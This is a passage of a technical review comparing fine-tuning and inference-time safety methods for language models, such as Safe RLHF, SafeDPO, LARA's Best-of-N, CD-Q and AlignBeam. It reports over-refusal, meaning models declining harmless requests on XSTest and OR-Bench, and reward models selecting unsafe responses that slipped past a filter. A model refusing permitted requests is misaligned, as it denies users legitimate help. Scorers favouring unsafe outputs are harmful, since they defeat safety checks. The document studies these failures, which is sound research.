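Ratings from people, the trained scorer and GPT-4 agree fairly well on safety but differ sharply on helpfulness. People rated the starting model by far the most helpful of the three they saw, while the trained scorer and GPT-4 both ranked it last. The trained scorer and GPT-4 also differ on the model trained only for helpfulness, which got the highest score from one and nearly the lowest from the other.

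Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of helpfulness. Kim and colleagues told annotators to ignore morality and safety when judging it. In their example, a frustrated pet owner asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. Annotators had to label a reply with practical methods as helpful and harmful, and a reply about managing frustration as unhelpful and harmless. In the PKU-SafeRLHF data, by contrast, replies like the one about managing frustration are often labeled both "safe" and "helpful". BeaverTails defines helpfulness without reference to harm, but the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators apparently didn't always separate the two, and the reward model was trained on their choices.

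The human figures also limit how many responses could have been both helpful and safe. For the starting model, the share can't exceed 43%, because only 43% of its responses were safe. For SafeDPO, it must be at least 44.2%, even if all its unsafe responses were helpful. SafeDPO therefore gave at least as many helpful, safe answers as the starting model, despite a much lower helpfulness score. With only 200 responses per model, the one-point gap between these limits is too small to be meaningful, but the true gap is probably larger.

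Human raters also show the judges' main fault, the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences separate ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in essay scoring and found that none of its 12 judge models showed more of it than the more susceptible of two human raters. Human labels deserve more trust than a judge's here mainly because the annotators received a clear definition, and because people are the ones who will read the answers.

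### Why GPT-4o-mini barely responded to λ

When Chittepu and colleagues raised λ for Best-of-N, the trained unified scorers gave lower scores for both harmfulness and helpfulness, as expected, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini not rating the two qualities separately. Across all methods and values of λ, its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the trained scorers. LARA gives up some helpfulness for more harmlessness, so the gain and the loss might cancel out in the ratings of an evaluator that treats the two as one quality. If this explanation is right, the flat result is not evidence against LARA, and the trained scorers are the better guide to the trade-off.

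The premise is plausible, given the other studies of judges. The prompts probably make the overlap worse, because under the harmlessness prompt a response should score higher if it follows the user's instructions, and one that is already safe "has to try to bring more helpful information". Some of the correlation may also be real, since a method that produces garbled text deserves low scores on both measures.

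But merged ratings can still vary. GPT-4's ratings in the SafeDPO comparison were almost completely merged, yet they ranged from 4.25 to 8.14 for helpfulness and from 4.71 to 9.92 for harmlessness, and both rose as the methods became safer. If GPT-4o-mini merges the qualities in the same way, a real improvement in safety should have raised both of its ratings. Elsewhere in the LARA experiments, its harmlessness ratings for ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q did improve as λ rose, so the same judge with the same prompts could evidently detect a penalty's effect when it was large enough.

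Nor does a low correlation make the trained scorers right. Two random number generators would have a correlation of about zero.

The simplest alternative is that the scorers detect differences a reader wouldn't notice. Best-of-N chooses among 20 responses from one frozen model, and many of those are probably similar. On some prompts, it will pick the same response at every λ tried. Raising λ from 0 to its calibrated value lowered the average cost by only 0.63 on LARA's own scale, and some of that drop may be scorer error that the unified models share.

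A coarse rating scale could also produce a flat result. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) finds that judges rating each response alone often give the same score to responses of different quality. It also finds that at least one rating in five differs from the judge's most frequent score for the same response. Averaging over 1,024 prompts would remove most of that inconsistency but not the effect of ties.

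An experiment could separate these explanations:

1. Find prompts on which Best-of-N returns different responses at λ = 0 and at λ*.
2. Show both responses to annotators in random order. Ask which is safer and, as a separate question, which does more of what the user asked, with "no difference" as an option.
3. Put the same questions about the same pairs to GPT-4o-mini, and have it rate each response alone as well.

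If people find the λ* response safer but less helpful, while GPT-4o-mini picks the same response on both questions or picks neither, that supports Chittepu and colleagues' explanation. If people mostly see no difference, the scorers are measuring something that doesn't matter to readers. If GPT-4o-mini's choices between the paired responses match people's, but it gives both responses the same score when rating each alone, the problem is the rating scale.

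If annotators pick the lower-cost response as safer about 65% of the time, as the 0.63 gap implies, the experiment would need only about 85 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from an even split. Until someone runs it, the flat ratings remain a reason to doubt that LARA's penalty makes a visible difference to Best-of-N on this model.

Kim and colleagues have already used a related check on helpfulness. When GPT-5.1 judged helpfulness, it preferred SafeDPO to the model trained only for helpfulness in 84.50% of all pairs, but in 62.11% of the pairs in which both responses were safe. Some of the drop may be due to the easier prompts that remain after filtering, but the drop suggests that much of SafeDPO's apparent advantage in helpfulness was an advantage in safety.

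### Over-refusal and XSTest

In all of these comparisons, most of the prompts invite harmful answers. Refusing such prompts is usually acceptable, so a model that refuses everything would have a perfect harmless ratio. Its helpfulness score would be low, but so would the score of a model that refuses only when it should. An evaluator needs harmless requests to detect over-refusal, because refusing those is plainly a mistake. The LARA evaluation on BeaverTails has no separate test with harmless requests.

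XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts resemble dangerous requests, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse to answer it. Because XSTest measures both over-refusal and compliance with unsafe requests, a model can't do well on both by answering everything or refusing everything.

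Kim and colleagues count both full and partial refusals of the safe prompts as over-refusal, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. This is an easier task for a judge than rating helpfulness from 1 to 10, because XSTest's designers have already decided which prompts are safe. Leaving that decision to a judge would be risky. *OR-Bench* (2024), a later over-refusal benchmark, reports that judge models can mislabel as toxic a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal, because it contains the word "illegal". A judge that made this error would fail to count some of the over-refusals that the test is meant to measure.

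XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately tricky, so the over-refusal rate on them will usually be higher than the rate in ordinary use. The test is also small. Each safe prompt accounts for 0.4 percentage points, so a two-point difference between methods is a difference of five prompts.

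## Fine-tuning and inference-time methods compared at the calibrated weight

Chittepu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with inference-time penalties most directly, giving Safe RLHF and their own inference-time methods the same limit on average cost. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ did about as well as SafeDPO and did not change the model's weights.

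### The experiment

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and used the results as reference models. They also trained a reward model and a cost model on the BeaverTails rankings. They then compared each reference model with two fine-tuned versions of it, one from Safe RLHF and one from SafeDPO, and with four inference-time methods: Best-of-20, ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q.

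Limiting average cost to −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen gave calibrated weights of 0.6 and 2.0, respectively. Safe RLHF training used the same limits. The methods were compared on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts for Llama and 256 for Qwen. GPT-4o-mini and the unified scorers from the Safe RLHF project graded the answers.

Every method starts from the same reference model, and Safe RLHF and Best-of-20 both optimize for high reward and low cost under the same limit. A difference between those two should therefore help show whether the penalty works better during fine-tuning or at inference time. Comparing results from separate papers can't isolate this effect, because the starting models and data usually differ too.

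### Results at λ*

Chittepu and colleagues plot their results without listing the values, so the table gives only the order of the methods for Llama.

| Question | Trained scorers | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Which method has the best trade-off? | Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF |
| How does Best-of-20 compare with SafeDPO? | More helpful, competitive on harmlessness | About equal |
| Which token-level method does best? | CD-Q | CD-Q |
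| How helpful are the token-level methods? | All three are less helpful than the reference model | ARGS and PARGS do poorly |

Safe RLHF's first place is the best-supported of these results, because both evaluators agree on it even though they disagree about how much λ matters. Best-of-20 is only "competitive" with SafeDPO, so SafeDPO may still be somewhat less harmful. If it is, neither method dominates the other, and the choice depends on how much harm the developer will accept.

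The appendix plots the Qwen results but doesn't state values or a ranking. It omits PARGS, which performed much like ARGS on Llama. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that Best-of-N is the best inference-time method and approaches the fine-tuned ones. They don't limit this conclusion to one model, but their written analysis covers only Llama. The Qwen averages also probably have about twice as much random error as the Llama averages, because they use a quarter as many prompts.

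### Checking the design

The methods can differ in harmfulness even when they are compared at a common limit. Safe RLHF adjusts λ to keep the average cost near −4, and Best-of-20 at λ* had an average cost of −4.131. SafeDPO has no such limit because it is designed to rule out unsafe responses altogether, so its average cost may settle well above or below −4. If it does, part of any difference in helpfulness comes from the difference in harmfulness.

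A researcher could remove this problem without retraining by adjusting λ until Best-of-20 has the same average cost as SafeDPO on the grading scorer, then comparing helpfulness alone. The same adjustment works for Safe RLHF, as long as the 20 samples include responses safe enough to match its average cost.

#### The fine-tuned baselines

Chittepu and colleagues ran Safe RLHF with the settings that Dai and colleagues had reported for a seven-billion-parameter model. They describe a single round of scorer training, whereas Dai and colleagues collected new data and retrained the scorers in each of three rounds. Safe RLHF still ranked first, although both choices probably worsened its results.

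SafeDPO may have been at a larger disadvantage. Chittepu and colleagues found no public code for it, so they wrote a script to edit the training pairs and ran ordinary DPO code on the result. They don't mention the margin Δ, which strengthens the effect of training on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. If they left it out, their version could be less safe than the original. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, SafeDPO scored better than Safe RLHF on both measures under the unified scorers, but here the order is reversed. The two experiments used different models, data and code, any of which could explain the reversal.

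Safe RLHF also did well when another group tested it. In an appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), it scores 4.05 for reward and −2.97 for cost, compared with 2.78 and −0.57 for reinforcement learning on reward alone. Only the paper's own method did better, at 4.22 and −3.03. Surprisingly, adding a safety constraint raised the reward. The paper attributes this to helpful answers tending to be harmless, but training on reward alone should then have found those answers too, so the reward-only run may have been weak.

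#### Sampling temperature

Chittepu and colleagues sampled from the 50 most likely tokens at a temperature of 1.2. This temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely by raising each probability to the power 1/1.2 and rescaling. If a model has a 1% chance of choosing a bad token at each of 100 steps, a temperature of 1.2 raises that chance to about 2.1%, and the share of responses with at least one bad token rises from 63% to 88%.

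Best-of-20 benefits from the extra variety and can discard the bad attempts, while a fine-tuned model gets only one attempt. The paper gives one set of sampling settings, so the fine-tuned models presumably used it too, but a developer deploying them could choose a lower temperature. This is another reason to think the experiment understates Safe RLHF's lead.

#### Shared scorer errors

If the scorers that graded the answers share mistakes with the scorers that guided the methods, some methods benefit more than others. Safe RLHF has the most room to exploit those mistakes, because it penalizes divergence from the reference model but sets no fixed limit on it. Best-of-20 has less, because its KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed about 2.05. SafeDPO probably has the least, because it learns from rankings and safety labels rather than scores.

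Shared mistakes would therefore help Safe RLHF most and SafeDPO least, which is close to the order the trained scorers produced. GPT-4o-mini also ranks Safe RLHF first, so scorer error probably doesn't explain all of Safe RLHF's lead. But GPT-4o-mini doesn't reproduce Best-of-20's advantage over SafeDPO in helpfulness, and some of that advantage may not be real.

#### Random variation

The comparison has no error bars. Averaging over 1,024 prompts keeps the error from the choice of prompts small, but doesn't reduce the error from differences between training runs. The standard errors from the three Safe RLHF runs by Kim and colleagues imply that a single run typically differs from the method's average by about 0.9 points of helpfulness and 1.1 points of cost.

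Best-of-N has less of this problem because the model never changes. Its scorers still come from a training run, and another run would give slightly different ones.

#### The token-level methods

The poor results for ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q are weak evidence against token-level guidance in general. All three used a guidance strength of w = 2 and considered 50 candidate tokens at each step. For ARGS, Khanov and colleagues used a guidance strength of 1.5 and 10 candidates, and found that very strong guidance made the text less coherent. Chittepu and colleagues don't report a search for better settings. These methods also may not reach the intended level of harm at λ*.

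The experiment also leaves out inference-time methods that don't use a penalty, so LARA's results don't show how these methods compare with fine-tuning. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), for example, drops λ because it is hard to balance reward and safety with Lagrangian methods. It adds a safety state to the generation process, with the aim of producing safe responses with a probability approaching one.

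### What each answer costs

Chittepu and colleagues trained Safe RLHF on four A100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and SafeDPO on two. They don't give training times. Their own method also requires some training because, unlike SafeDPO, it needs a reward model and a cost model. They trained both on the rankings, using two A100s.

The methods use very different amounts of computation at inference. The table estimates the computation for a 200-token answer by counting each time any model processes a token. The estimates assume that the scorers are as large as the model generating the answer, that the software caches earlier results rather than reprocessing text, and that the prompt is short enough to ignore.

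| Method | Tokens generated | Tokens scored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF or SafeDPO | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| CD-Q | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Best-of-20 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| ARGS or PARGS | 200 | 20,000 | 20,200 |

ARGS and PARGS are the worst options because they have to score 50 possible continuations at every step, once for reward and once for cost. With these settings, they use more computation than Best-of-20 and produce less helpful answers. CD-Q needs far less computation because Chittepu and colleagues built its value functions to predict the values of all possible next tokens in one pass. If someone could fix its loss of helpfulness, it would be a much more practical alternative to fine-tuning than Best-of-20.

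#### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Fine-tuning costs more at the start, and Best-of-N costs more for every answer. Let F be the computation needed to fine-tune the model and C the computation needed to calibrate λ. Let g be the cost of generating one response and s the cost of scoring it with both scorers. After M answers, the totals are:

Safe RLHF: F + M · g

Best-of-N: C + M · N · (g + s)

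Both methods need a reward model and a cost model, so the cost of training those cancels out. Setting the totals equal gives the break-even point:

M = (F − C) / ((N − 1) · g + N · s)

The following figures are assumptions, because the paper doesn't report how much compute each method uses. Suppose that Safe RLHF takes ten hours on four GPUs, or 144,000 GPU-seconds, and that a response takes 0.04 GPU-seconds to generate and 0.02 to score, since GPUs read finished text faster than they write new text. Calibration with 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts then takes 2,400 GPU-seconds. Each Best-of-20 answer takes 19 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.16 GPU-seconds more than an answer from the fine-tuned model.

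The break-even point is then about 122,000 answers. A research group that generates 1,000 answers a day would reach it in four months, and a service that generates 100,000 a day would reach it in a little over a day.

A larger model doesn't change the break-even point much, because training and inference both take more compute. If a round of Safe RLHF on a seven-billion-parameter model takes 15 hours on eight GPUs, and a response takes 0.1 GPU-seconds to generate and 0.05 to score, the break-even point is about 147,000 answers.

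Best-of-N is less likely to save compute against SafeDPO, because only Best-of-N needs the scorers and their training compute no longer cancels out. As a rough guide, *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary DPO on an eight-billion-parameter coding model took about five hours on four H800 GPUs, or 20 GPU-hours. Assuming the same compute per response as for the seven-billion-parameter model, Best-of-20 would break even at about 23,000 answers if the scorers required no compute. If training the scorers took more than about 18 GPU-hours, Best-of-20 would use more compute from the first answer.

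These estimates don't include the memory that the two scorers use while the system runs, or the annotation that Safe RLHF and Best-of-N both need.

### Changing the limit later

Best-of-N's main practical advantage is that the developer can change the limit on harm quickly. The developer only has to repeat the two-minute search for λ, using the existing scores of the 40,000 calibration responses.

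A fine-tuned model needs a new training run for every λ, even with the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues, which can also find a new λ from saved scores. In the first example above, a developer who changed the limit once a week would use 144,000 GPU-seconds each time. Retraining would take less compute than Best-of-20 only if the service gave more than about 124,000 answers a week.

The advantage grows when several limits apply at once. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* argues for inference-time methods on the grounds that acceptable thresholds can vary widely between users, contexts and tasks. A company might want a stricter limit for a homework helper than for a tool used by toxicologists. It could serve both with one model by using Best-of-N with different values of λ, whereas the fine-tuning methods compared here would require a separate model for each limit.

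But changing λ doesn't help if the model rarely gives safe enough responses. Best-of-20 could not reach a limit of −5 on Llama at any λ. Fine-tuning might reach it, because training can make rare safe responses common. Some other changes also take more than two minutes. Replacing the reference model requires 40,000 new responses for calibration, and changing the definition of harm requires new labels for both approaches and a new cost model for Best-of-N.

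### A comparison on coding models

Wu and colleagues compared a different set of methods on Code-LLaMA3-8B, a model that other developers had fine-tuned for programming. That fine-tuning had badly weakened its safety. The inference-time methods were SafeDecoding, which restricts the choice of tokens, and Self-Reminder, which adds a fixed safety instruction. For fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues ran DPO on 20,000 examples from HH-RLHF. One version updated all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and needs fewer computing resources.

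Their own method, EnchTable, changes the coding model's weights without training it. They fine-tune a safe model on harmful answers until it is no longer safe, then subtract its new weights from the original ones. The difference should represent what made the model safe, so they scale it and add it to the coding model's weights.

The table shows the average share of programming problems that each version solved on two tests, and the average share of unsafe responses to four sets of harmful questions.

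| Method | Problems solved | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 67% | 80% |
| SafeDecoding | 53% | 50% |
| Self-Reminder | 43% | 28% |
| DPO, all weights | 60% | 26% |
| DPO, LoRA | 65% | 53% |
| EnchTable | 65% | 5% |

DPO on all the weights beat both inference-time methods on both measures, though it was only slightly safer than Self-Reminder. LoRA training kept more of the model's programming ability but left it slightly less safe than SafeDecoding did. So the choice of fine-tuning method matters as much here as the choice between fine-tuning and inference-time methods. EnchTable did best overall, and Wu and colleagues report that it takes 395 seconds.

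This is only indirect evidence about calibrated penalties, because neither SafeDecoding nor Self-Reminder, as Wu and colleagues describe them, weighs a reward against a cost, and nobody set a common limit on harm. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The untreated model's unsafe rate is 80.2% in the main results but 63.1% in the discussion of the inference-time methods. Relative to the lower rate, SafeDecoding removed only about a fifth of the unsafe responses.

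The outcome still fits the LARA results in one respect. Methods that change token probabilities during generation, such as SafeDecoding, ARGS and PARGS, made the answers worse in these tests. Best-of-N avoids this because it chooses among responses generated with the model's token probabilities unchanged.

### Using both at once

A developer can also fine-tune a model and then apply Best-of-N to it. Pandit and colleagues did this with their own CS-RLHF model and with a Safe RLHF model. For each of 80 prompts, they generated ten responses and kept the one with the highest value of

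r(x, y) − λ · max(c(x, y) − d, 0)

where d is the highest cost that carries no penalty. Among responses within that limit, Best-of-N therefore chooses purely on helpfulness.

One human expert reviewed the responses that each system chose.

| Judgement | CS-RLHF with Best-of-10 | Safe RLHF with Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76 of 80 | 49 of 80 |
| Helpful | 73 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Safe and helpful | 73 of 80 | 44 of 80 |

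Pandit and colleagues summarise this as over 90% safe for their approach, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF. Both systems used fine-tuning and Best-of-10, so the gap comes from differences between the fine-tuned models and possibly between their scorers, not from an advantage of inference-time selection over fine-tuning.

The paper gives little evidence that Best-of-10 itself made the answers safer. With Best-of-10, people judged 95% of the CS-RLHF responses and 61% of the Safe RLHF responses to be safe, compared with 93.6% and 64.0% on another set of prompts where each model gave only one response. The Best-of-10 test used only 80 prompts, so its 95% confidence intervals run from about 88% to 98% for CS-RLHF and about 50% to 71% for Safe RLHF, and both single-response figures fall inside them. The two sets of prompts may have differed in difficulty, however, and a proper test would compare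 one response with the best of ten on the same prompts.

Ten attempts helped Safe RLHF less than expected. If every response had an independent 64% chance of being safe, all ten would be unsafe only about once in 27,000 prompts. Yet the expert judged the chosen response unsafe for 31 of the 80 prompts. Either the model gives mostly unsafe responses to certain prompts, so that more attempts don't help, or the scores ranked unsafe responses above safe ones. More samples would do little for either problem; the first calls for more fine-tuning and the second for a better cost model.

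The single-response test also partly separates the effects of the two changes that Pandit and colleagues made to Safe RLHF. Replacing only the form of the penalty raised the share of safe responses from 64.0% to 70.3%. Replacing only the cost model raised it to 75.3%, and replacing both raised it to 93.6%. A better cost model could also help an inference-time method, without any retraining of the model that writes the answers.

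### Larger models and more samples

Chittepu and colleagues repeated their calibration on Llama-3.1-8B and found that λ* again met the limit on harm. They didn't fine-tune that model for comparison, so the result supports the calculation of λ but not the ranking of methods.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) tested a method much like LARA's Best-of-N on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model generated 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard removed those it classified as unsafe, and a reward model chose the best of the rest. A separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark then judged whether the chosen response was safe.

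With a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, the share of unsafe responses rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When Wachi and colleagues switched to Skywork, a newer reward model from another group, the share fell to 6.8%. The candidate responses, the filter and the safety judgements were the same in both cases, so the reward model alone determined whether extra samples raised or lowered the share of unsafe responses.

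This happens because Llama Guard lets some unsafe responses through, and a reward model that scores complete answers highly may rank them above safe ones. With 256 samples, 1.6% of prompts had only unsafe responses left after filtering, whichever reward model was used. The difference between the reward models came from prompts with at least one safe response available. The Safe RLHF reward model chose an unsafe response anyway in 11.7% of cases, and Skywork did so in 5.3%.

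LARA uses a penalty instead of a filter, but it could fail in a similar way. If the cost model gives a harmful response a low cost, the penalty barely lowers the response's score, and a high reward can still rank it first. It is unknown how often this happens with 20 samples and a λ of 0.6. The reward model that did badly here comes from the same project as the scorers used to evaluate LARA, so their scores might not reveal the problem if they favor the same responses.

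Wachi and colleagues also did not include a fine-tuned model in their comparison. Neither their experiment nor the calibration on Llama-3.1-8B shows whether Safe RLHF keeps its lead over Best-of-N beyond three billion parameters. A larger reference model might generate more responses that are both safe and helpful for Best-of-N to select, which would narrow the gap, but it might also improve more with fine-tuning.

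## What happens when the penalty is too weak or too strong

A penalty weight is too low if the model's average cost exceeds the limit τ. It is too high if a smaller weight would also meet the limit and give more helpful answers. Both definitions depend on the limit, so a weight that is too low for a limit of −4 can be too high for a limit of −3.

Some methods, such as SafeDPO with its margin Δ and BSO with its penalty C, have a setting for the strength of the penalty but no limit on average cost. A developer can still tell that the setting is too high if raising it makes answers less helpful and no safer.

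### Best-of-N with the wrong weight

Chittepu and colleagues ran Best-of-20 on each model at λ = 0, at the calibrated weight λ*, and at a deliberately excessive weight λ_max. In that order, λ was 0, 0.6 and 2.0 for Llama and 0, 2.0 and 3.0 for Qwen. Their plots of average reward and average cost against λ show that average cost exceeds the limit below λ*, while above it the responses meet the limit but their reward keeps falling. The boundary is not quite as sharp as they suggest, because a λ of roughly 0.4 would probably have met Llama's limit too.

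The plots don't include figures for the lost reward, but we can bound it using the way Best-of-N chooses responses. Suppose that raising the weight from λ₁ to λ₂ lowers the average cost by D. The responses chosen at λ₁ have the higher combined scores at that weight, so switching to the new ones lowers the average reward by at least λ₁D. The new responses have the higher combined scores at λ₂, so the loss is at most λ₂D. The table shows these bounds, calculated from the average costs that Chittepu and colleagues measured for Llama.

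| Change in λ | Fall in average cost | Loss of average reward | Reward lost per point of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.605 | 0.63 | 0.08 to 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.35 |
| 0.605 to 1.662 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 0.61 to 1.66 |
| 1.662 to 17.373 | 0.14 | 0.24 to 2.48 | 1.66 to 17.37 |

Raising the penalty weight to its calibrated value removed most of the cost that Best-of-20 could remove, with little loss of reward. Between weights of 0.605 and 1.662, removing each further point of cost lost at least 1.7 times as much reward as before. The bounds are exact if Best-of-N ranks the same 20 candidates at every weight, and approximate if it draws new ones.

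Returns diminish because Best-of-N has only 20 candidates for each prompt. As λ rises, fewer prompts have a safer candidate left to switch to, and the remaining switches lose more reward for each point of cost they remove. Choosing from these candidates also limits the damage from a weight that is far too high, because the user still gets a response that the frozen model generated normally.

The experiment tests only fairly mild over-penalising. λ_max is a little over three times the calibrated weight for Llama and only one and a half times for Qwen. A designer who guesses a weight without calibrating it could easily be off by more.

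The evidence of harm from too weak a penalty is also less dramatic than the paper's wording. Chittepu and colleagues describe the responses at λ = 0 as highly harmful, based on the unified scorers, but on their own cost model, Llama's average at λ = 0 was only 0.5 above the limit. Because GPT-4o-mini's ratings were flat, it is also uncertain how much a reader would notice the effects of a penalty that is too weak or too strong.

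### Why CD-Q keeps getting safer

By contrast, the harmlessness of CD-Q, which guides each token with a prediction of future reward and cost, rose with every increase in λ, as measured by both the unified scorers and GPT-4o-mini.

This is likely because CD-Q doesn't depend on a fixed set of finished responses. In the LARA experiments, the guidance strength was 2, so one extra point of predicted cost divides a token's odds by e^(2λ), which is 3.3 at λ = 0.6 and 55 at λ = 2.0. CD-Q applies the penalty at every token, so a larger λ can steer the model into text that would almost never appear among 20 ordinary samples.

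CD-Q keeps getting safer as λ grows, but that doesn't make a large λ a good choice, because the unified scorers already rated CD-Q less helpful than the unguided model. A designer with a limit on average cost would still want the smallest λ that meets the limit, and would have to find it by measurement.

### Mixing in a safer model

Other inference-time methods control safety by mixing the predictions of two models. SafeDecoding, which lost to fine-tuning in the tests on coding models, is one of them. It combines the base model's probability for the next token, p_b, with that of a safety expert, p_e, which is a copy of the base model with extra safety training:

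p = p_b + α · (p_e − p_b)

At α = 0 the output comes from the base model alone, and at α = 1 it comes from the expert. The developer faces the same choice in setting α as in setting an exchange rate between reward and cost, although α is not itself such a rate. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) point out in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* that a large α gives stronger safety but can make the text worse, while a small one preserves quality but gives weaker protection.

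The method adjusts the strength for each prompt. Before generating, the base model scores the prompt from 0 to 10 for severity, actionability, evasion and targeting. The method combines these scores into a single risk score and sets α to 0.9 if it is above 5, and to 0.1 otherwise. It then mixes in the expert only at tokens where the accumulated disagreement between the two models exceeds a threshold.

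This should spare ordinary prompts from a penalty meant for dangerous ones, but the cut-off is abrupt. The risk score is either the severity or the average of the severity and the mean of the two highest other scores, whichever is larger. A prompt with a severity of 4 and other scores of 8, 6 and 2 has a risk of 5.5 and gets an α of 0.9. If the 8 drops to 6, the risk is exactly 5 and α falls to 0.1. A small error in the model's own assessment can therefore make the penalty much weaker or stronger.

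#### AlignBeam

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested their method, AlignBeam, at different strengths. AlignBeam mixes the predictions of a target model with those of a small, safety-trained "anchor" model, even if the two models divide text into different tokens. By default, it does this only for the first six tokens. The target model then finishes three versions of the answer by itself, and a judge model picks the safest.

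With Llama-3.1-8B as the target and α = 0.5, refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 17.5% to 94.4%. Raising α further didn't increase them. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the anchor gives "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 90% and "Sure" 0%, while the target gives "I" 5% and "Sure" 60%. A decoder that takes the most likely token switches from "Sure" to "I" when α passes 0.38, and raising α further doesn't change its choice.

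How long the mixing lasted mattered more, and even a strong intervention can be too weak if it stops too soon. In a test with α = 0.85, three mixed tokens were enough to bring AdvBench refusals to 92.7%. A mathematics model needed 20, because with only six it would begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway.

AlignBeam also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more harmless requests. Its refusal rate rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on the hard version of OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous. The rate stayed near 20% at every α tested. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the anchor's own tendency to refuse sets this rate, not the mixing weight. That is plausible, partly because AlignBeam considers only the anchor's 50 most likely tokens at each mixed step, so the anchor shapes the choice even when α is small. If so, lowering α wouldn't reduce mistaken refusals, and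 a developer would need a better anchor.

Refusals on XSTest rose much more, from 5.6% to 40.0%, but this increase is hard to interpret because Chawla and colleagues list all 450 XSTest prompts as harmless, when 200 are unsafe. If the percentages cover all 450, many of the new refusals were justified. The OR-Bench result is therefore better evidence of over-refusal.

AlignBeam lowered scores on mathematics and medical exam questions by only 0.4 percentage points each. Such tests are unlikely to reveal over-refusal, because a maths problem doesn't resemble a dangerous request.

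### Fixed weights in fine-tuning

In the seven fixed-weight runs by Dai and colleagues, weights of 0.01 and 0.5 made the model more helpful but less harmless, while weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the opposite. Only weights of 1 and 2 gave a reasonable balance, and both did worse than Safe RLHF's adjustable weight.

A very large weight may also have done damage by making the KL penalty relatively weaker. Safe RLHF divides the combined score by 1 + λ, but the formula for the fixed-weight runs does not. If the training code followed that formula, the KL penalty mattered less as λ grew. With β = 0.1, one point of cost lowers the objective as much as a KL divergence of 10 at λ = 1, or 1,000 at λ = 100. A model trained at λ = 100 would have had almost nothing to keep it close to the reference model, so its poor answers might reflect drift as well as excessive caution.

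#### The same λ in two methods

The useful range of weights depends on the method and the scorers, as the PeCAN and MoCAN models retrained by Kim and colleagues show. Helpfulness is 0 for their starting model and 10 for the model trained only for helpfulness.

| Method | λ | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 5.35 | 48.38% | 0.38 |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 0.85 | 87.88% | −3.94 |
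| PeCAN | 3.2 | 0.61 | 90.63% | −4.33 |
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 5.97 | 40.50% | 1.64 |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 6.51 | 40.13% | 1.59 |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 6.02 | 45.13% | 0.91 |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 5.97 | 49.75% | 0.24 |

Suppose the limit on average cost is zero. PeCAN is slightly over the limit at λ = 0.15 and far below it at λ = 1.0, where it has lost most of its helpfulness. Its best weight must be between the two, probably close to 0.15. MoCAN still exceeds the limit at λ = 2.0. A developer who used a weight of 1 for both methods would therefore over-penalise with PeCAN and under-penalise with MoCAN.

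Part of the difference comes from units, because PeCAN has no separate cost model and a "point" of cost means something different in each method. PeCAN shows the same diminishing returns as Best-of-N. Raising λ from 0.15 to 1.0 increased its harmless ratio by 39.5 percentage points, but more than tripling λ after that added less than 3 points.

#### CS-RLHF at a weight of 30

Pandit and colleagues compared a fixed penalty weight of 30 with a weight that varied between 3 and 10 during training. With the varying weight, nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts moved to the safe side of the threshold, and the rest stayed unsafe. With the weight fixed at 30, every response was on the safe side, but many had low rewards. They acknowledge that the strong penalty suppressed answers that were safe and potentially useful.

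The loss of helpfulness is surprising, because CS-RLHF applies no penalty while the average cost is within the limit. In theory, training should then recover any reward it gave up needlessly. One possible explanation is that training overshoots. Whenever the average exceeds the limit, a weight of 30 pushes the model very strongly away from anything the cost model scores as harmful, including borderline answers that are safe. The model may not recover before training ends.

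The comparison changes both the size of the weight and how it behaves, so it can't show which mattered more. The costs also come from the cost model used in training, so the perfect safety record is less impressive than it looks.

### When a stronger penalty makes training worse

In theory, increasing the penalty never makes the ideal policy less safe, but in practice it can make a trained model less safe. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with BSO, using eight values of the penalty C from 5 to 50. At the lowest values, the model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer. The balance between helpfulness and safety was best at C = 30, and the harmless ratio fell at values of 40 and above.

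Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to a safety term that outweighs the helpfulness signal. That explains why answers become less helpful, but not why they become less safe. Failed training is the more likely cause, though the grading scorer's results may also not match the safety labels used to train the model.

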